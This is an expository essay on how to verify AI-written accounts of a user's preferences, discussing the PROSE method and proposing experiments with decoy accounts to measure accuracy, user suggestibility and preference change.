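An account can predict well overall and still contain false claims. A program can check each claim against the person's past behavior. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes PROSE, a method that learns how someone likes to write and includes such a check.

PROSE starts with a text by the user, such as an email. A language model writes its own version, compares the two, and describes the preferences that would explain the differences. It then writes a new version using that description, and repeats the process up to five times. The model then splits the description into separate claims, such as "use emojis", and scores each claim against the user's relevant earlier texts, from −2 (clearly contradicted) to +2 (clearly supported). PROSE deletes claims whose average score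 falls below a threshold.

The check removed claims that overfitted a single text, such as "include personal details about characters". But it improved the results by only 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on a scale from using no preferences to using the true ones. According to the researchers, the deleted claims had rarely contradicted the user's true preferences or changed the writing much. The test also used GPT-4o in place of real users, apart from 16 people who compared finished texts, so it shows little about how well the check works on a real person's inconsistent record.

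Such checks miss several kinds of error. A claim that fits nearly everyone, such as "You like clear instructions", can pass because the user's texts support it. Scoring the claim against other people's texts as well would expose this. The checks also can't find preferences that the account left out or tell whether a stated reason is right. If a user's emails are all short, they support both "You prefer short emails" and "You keep emails short because you respect people's time", although the user may just dislike typing. And if the same model writes and judges the claim, it can misread the texts the same way both times.

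### Prediction is not preference either

Choices also reflect habit, error and circumstance, so an account could predict every choice and still be wrong about what the person prefers. A woman may order takeaway four nights a week because her train gets in at nine. The account "You prefer takeaway to cooking" would predict her orders very well until her working hours changed. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this difficulty the "inversion problem".

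In the PROSE experiments, the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so they could compare the model's descriptions with the true preferences, which is rarely possible. If having no description counts as 0 percent and having the true one counts as 100 percent, PROSE's descriptions scored 73 percent on how well the model's writing suited the user, but only 39 percent on how well they matched the true preferences. For example, when a user wanted texts "in the style of a tweet", models tended to infer a liking for emojis and particular hashtags. The two percentages come from different rating scales, so the comparison is rough. Still, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues show that a description can lead a model to write roughly what the user wants while getting the user's preferences partly wrong.

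This objection limits what held-out choices can prove, but researchers can still learn from them by picking choices made in different circumstances. If the woman still orders takeaway on evenings when she gets home at five, the train is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also compare her choices with what she wrote beforehand. If she wrote that she loves cooking and wishes she had time for it, "You prefer takeaway" is a poor account of her preferences, even if it predicts her orders well. An account that fits neither her choices nor her earlier description has very little support, even if she approves it.

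### One complete study

A single experiment can measure whether accounts are accurate, how readily people approve false ones, and whether reading an account changes what people choose. It has five steps:

1. Collect a set of choices from each participant (set A) and write an account from it.
2. Collect a second set (set B) before anyone sees an account.
3. Randomly show each participant their own account, a decoy, or no account.
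4. Ask everyone who read an account whether it is right, claim by claim.
5. Collect a third set (set C), partly on the same day and partly some weeks later.

The questions in sets B and C should be similar but not identical, and half of the participants should get the sets in the opposite order. Otherwise, a difference between the sets might only mean that one was easier to predict. In the group that reads nothing, the researchers also assign each person a decoy and score it against that person's choices without showing it to them. They repeat a few questions from set B in that group to measure the retest ceiling.

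If the accounts are accurate, a person's own account should predict set B much better than a decoy or an average person's account. If people can also recognise an accurate account, they should approve their own far more often than decoys. If people are suggestible, they should approve decoys that predict set B badly. If reading an account changes preferences, decoys should predict set C better than set B among people who read them, but not among people who read nothing. All of these can be true at once.

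The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group and account | Approve it | Choices in B it predicts | Choices in C it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read their own account | 85% | 72% | 73% |
| Read a decoy | 60% | 54% | 63% |
| Read nothing, scored with an unseen decoy | – | 54% | 54% |
| Read nothing, scored with an average person's account | – | 58% | 58% |

The accounts in this example are fairly accurate. They predict 72 percent of participants' choices, 14 points more than an average person's account does. Participants made those choices before reading anything, so what they read can't explain the result.

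Users' approval is much less informative. They approve 85 percent of the accounts of their own preferences and 60 percent of decoys, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The developer would be right to trust these accounts because of set B, not because users approved them.

Suggestibility may not explain all of the 60 percent, because people may accept a decoy simply because it is vague. After set C, the researchers can show the unseen decoys to the group that read nothing, correctly labelled as descriptions of someone else, and ask whether they fit. If 40 percent say yes, presenting a decoy as a description of the reader raised approval by 20 points.

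Reading a decoy also changed people's choices. Among people who read them, decoys predicted 54 percent of set B and 63 percent of set C. Among people who didn't, the figure stayed at 54 percent, so the passage of time can't explain the nine-point rise. If only the 60 percent who approved the decoy changed, their choices must have moved by 15 points on average (9 / 0.60). The nine-point estimate comes from random assignment and doesn't require the assumption that only approvers changed, who were self-selected. The choices collected some weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

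Without set B, the researchers would have seen that people approved 60 percent of decoys and that decoys predicted 63 percent of their later choices. The decoys would have looked better than an average person's account, though they were worse.

The study doesn't have to be very large if the effects are this big. With 20 choices in each set, the change in a person's score from B to C might have a standard deviation of about 17 points, much of it due to chance. With about 56 people per group, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-point shift. The same chance of detecting a three-point shift would require about 500 per group.

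### A cheaper version for a product team

A product team can get part of this from its ordinary records. It writes accounts from users' activity up to a certain date and sets aside the next two weeks of activity as set B. It then gives a random half of users access to the page that displays the accounts, and uses all users' activity in the following weeks as set C.

The team can use the system's own mistakes instead of making decoys. It sorts claims by whether they predicted set B better than an average person's account would, then compares how often users approve each kind. If users approve 80 percent of the successful claims and 70 percent of the failed ones (invented numbers again), their approval is only weak evidence that a claim is right.

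Two problems could bias the results. First, recommending films based on an account makes the account look accurate, because users mostly choose from the films they see. The team should therefore make a small, random share of recommendations without using the account, and count only choices from those. Second, some claims will fail in set B by chance and do better in set C even if nobody reads them. The team can measure that improvement among users who can't yet see the page, and should count only the extra improvement among users who can.

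The simpler version avoids deception, recruitment and extra questions, but it doesn't give a clean measure of suggestibility. A user who approves "You like jazz" after two weeks without playing any may be agreeing with whatever the page displays, or she may listen to jazz on vinyl. The team also lacks a description of her preferences that she gave before seeing the account. And because users rarely face the same choice twice, the team can't measure how consistently they choose, so it doesn't know how accurate any account's predictions could be. The team could also easily miss preference change. If most of the claims users read are already true, their choices have little room to move towards them, so finding no shift wouldn't show what a false claim would do.
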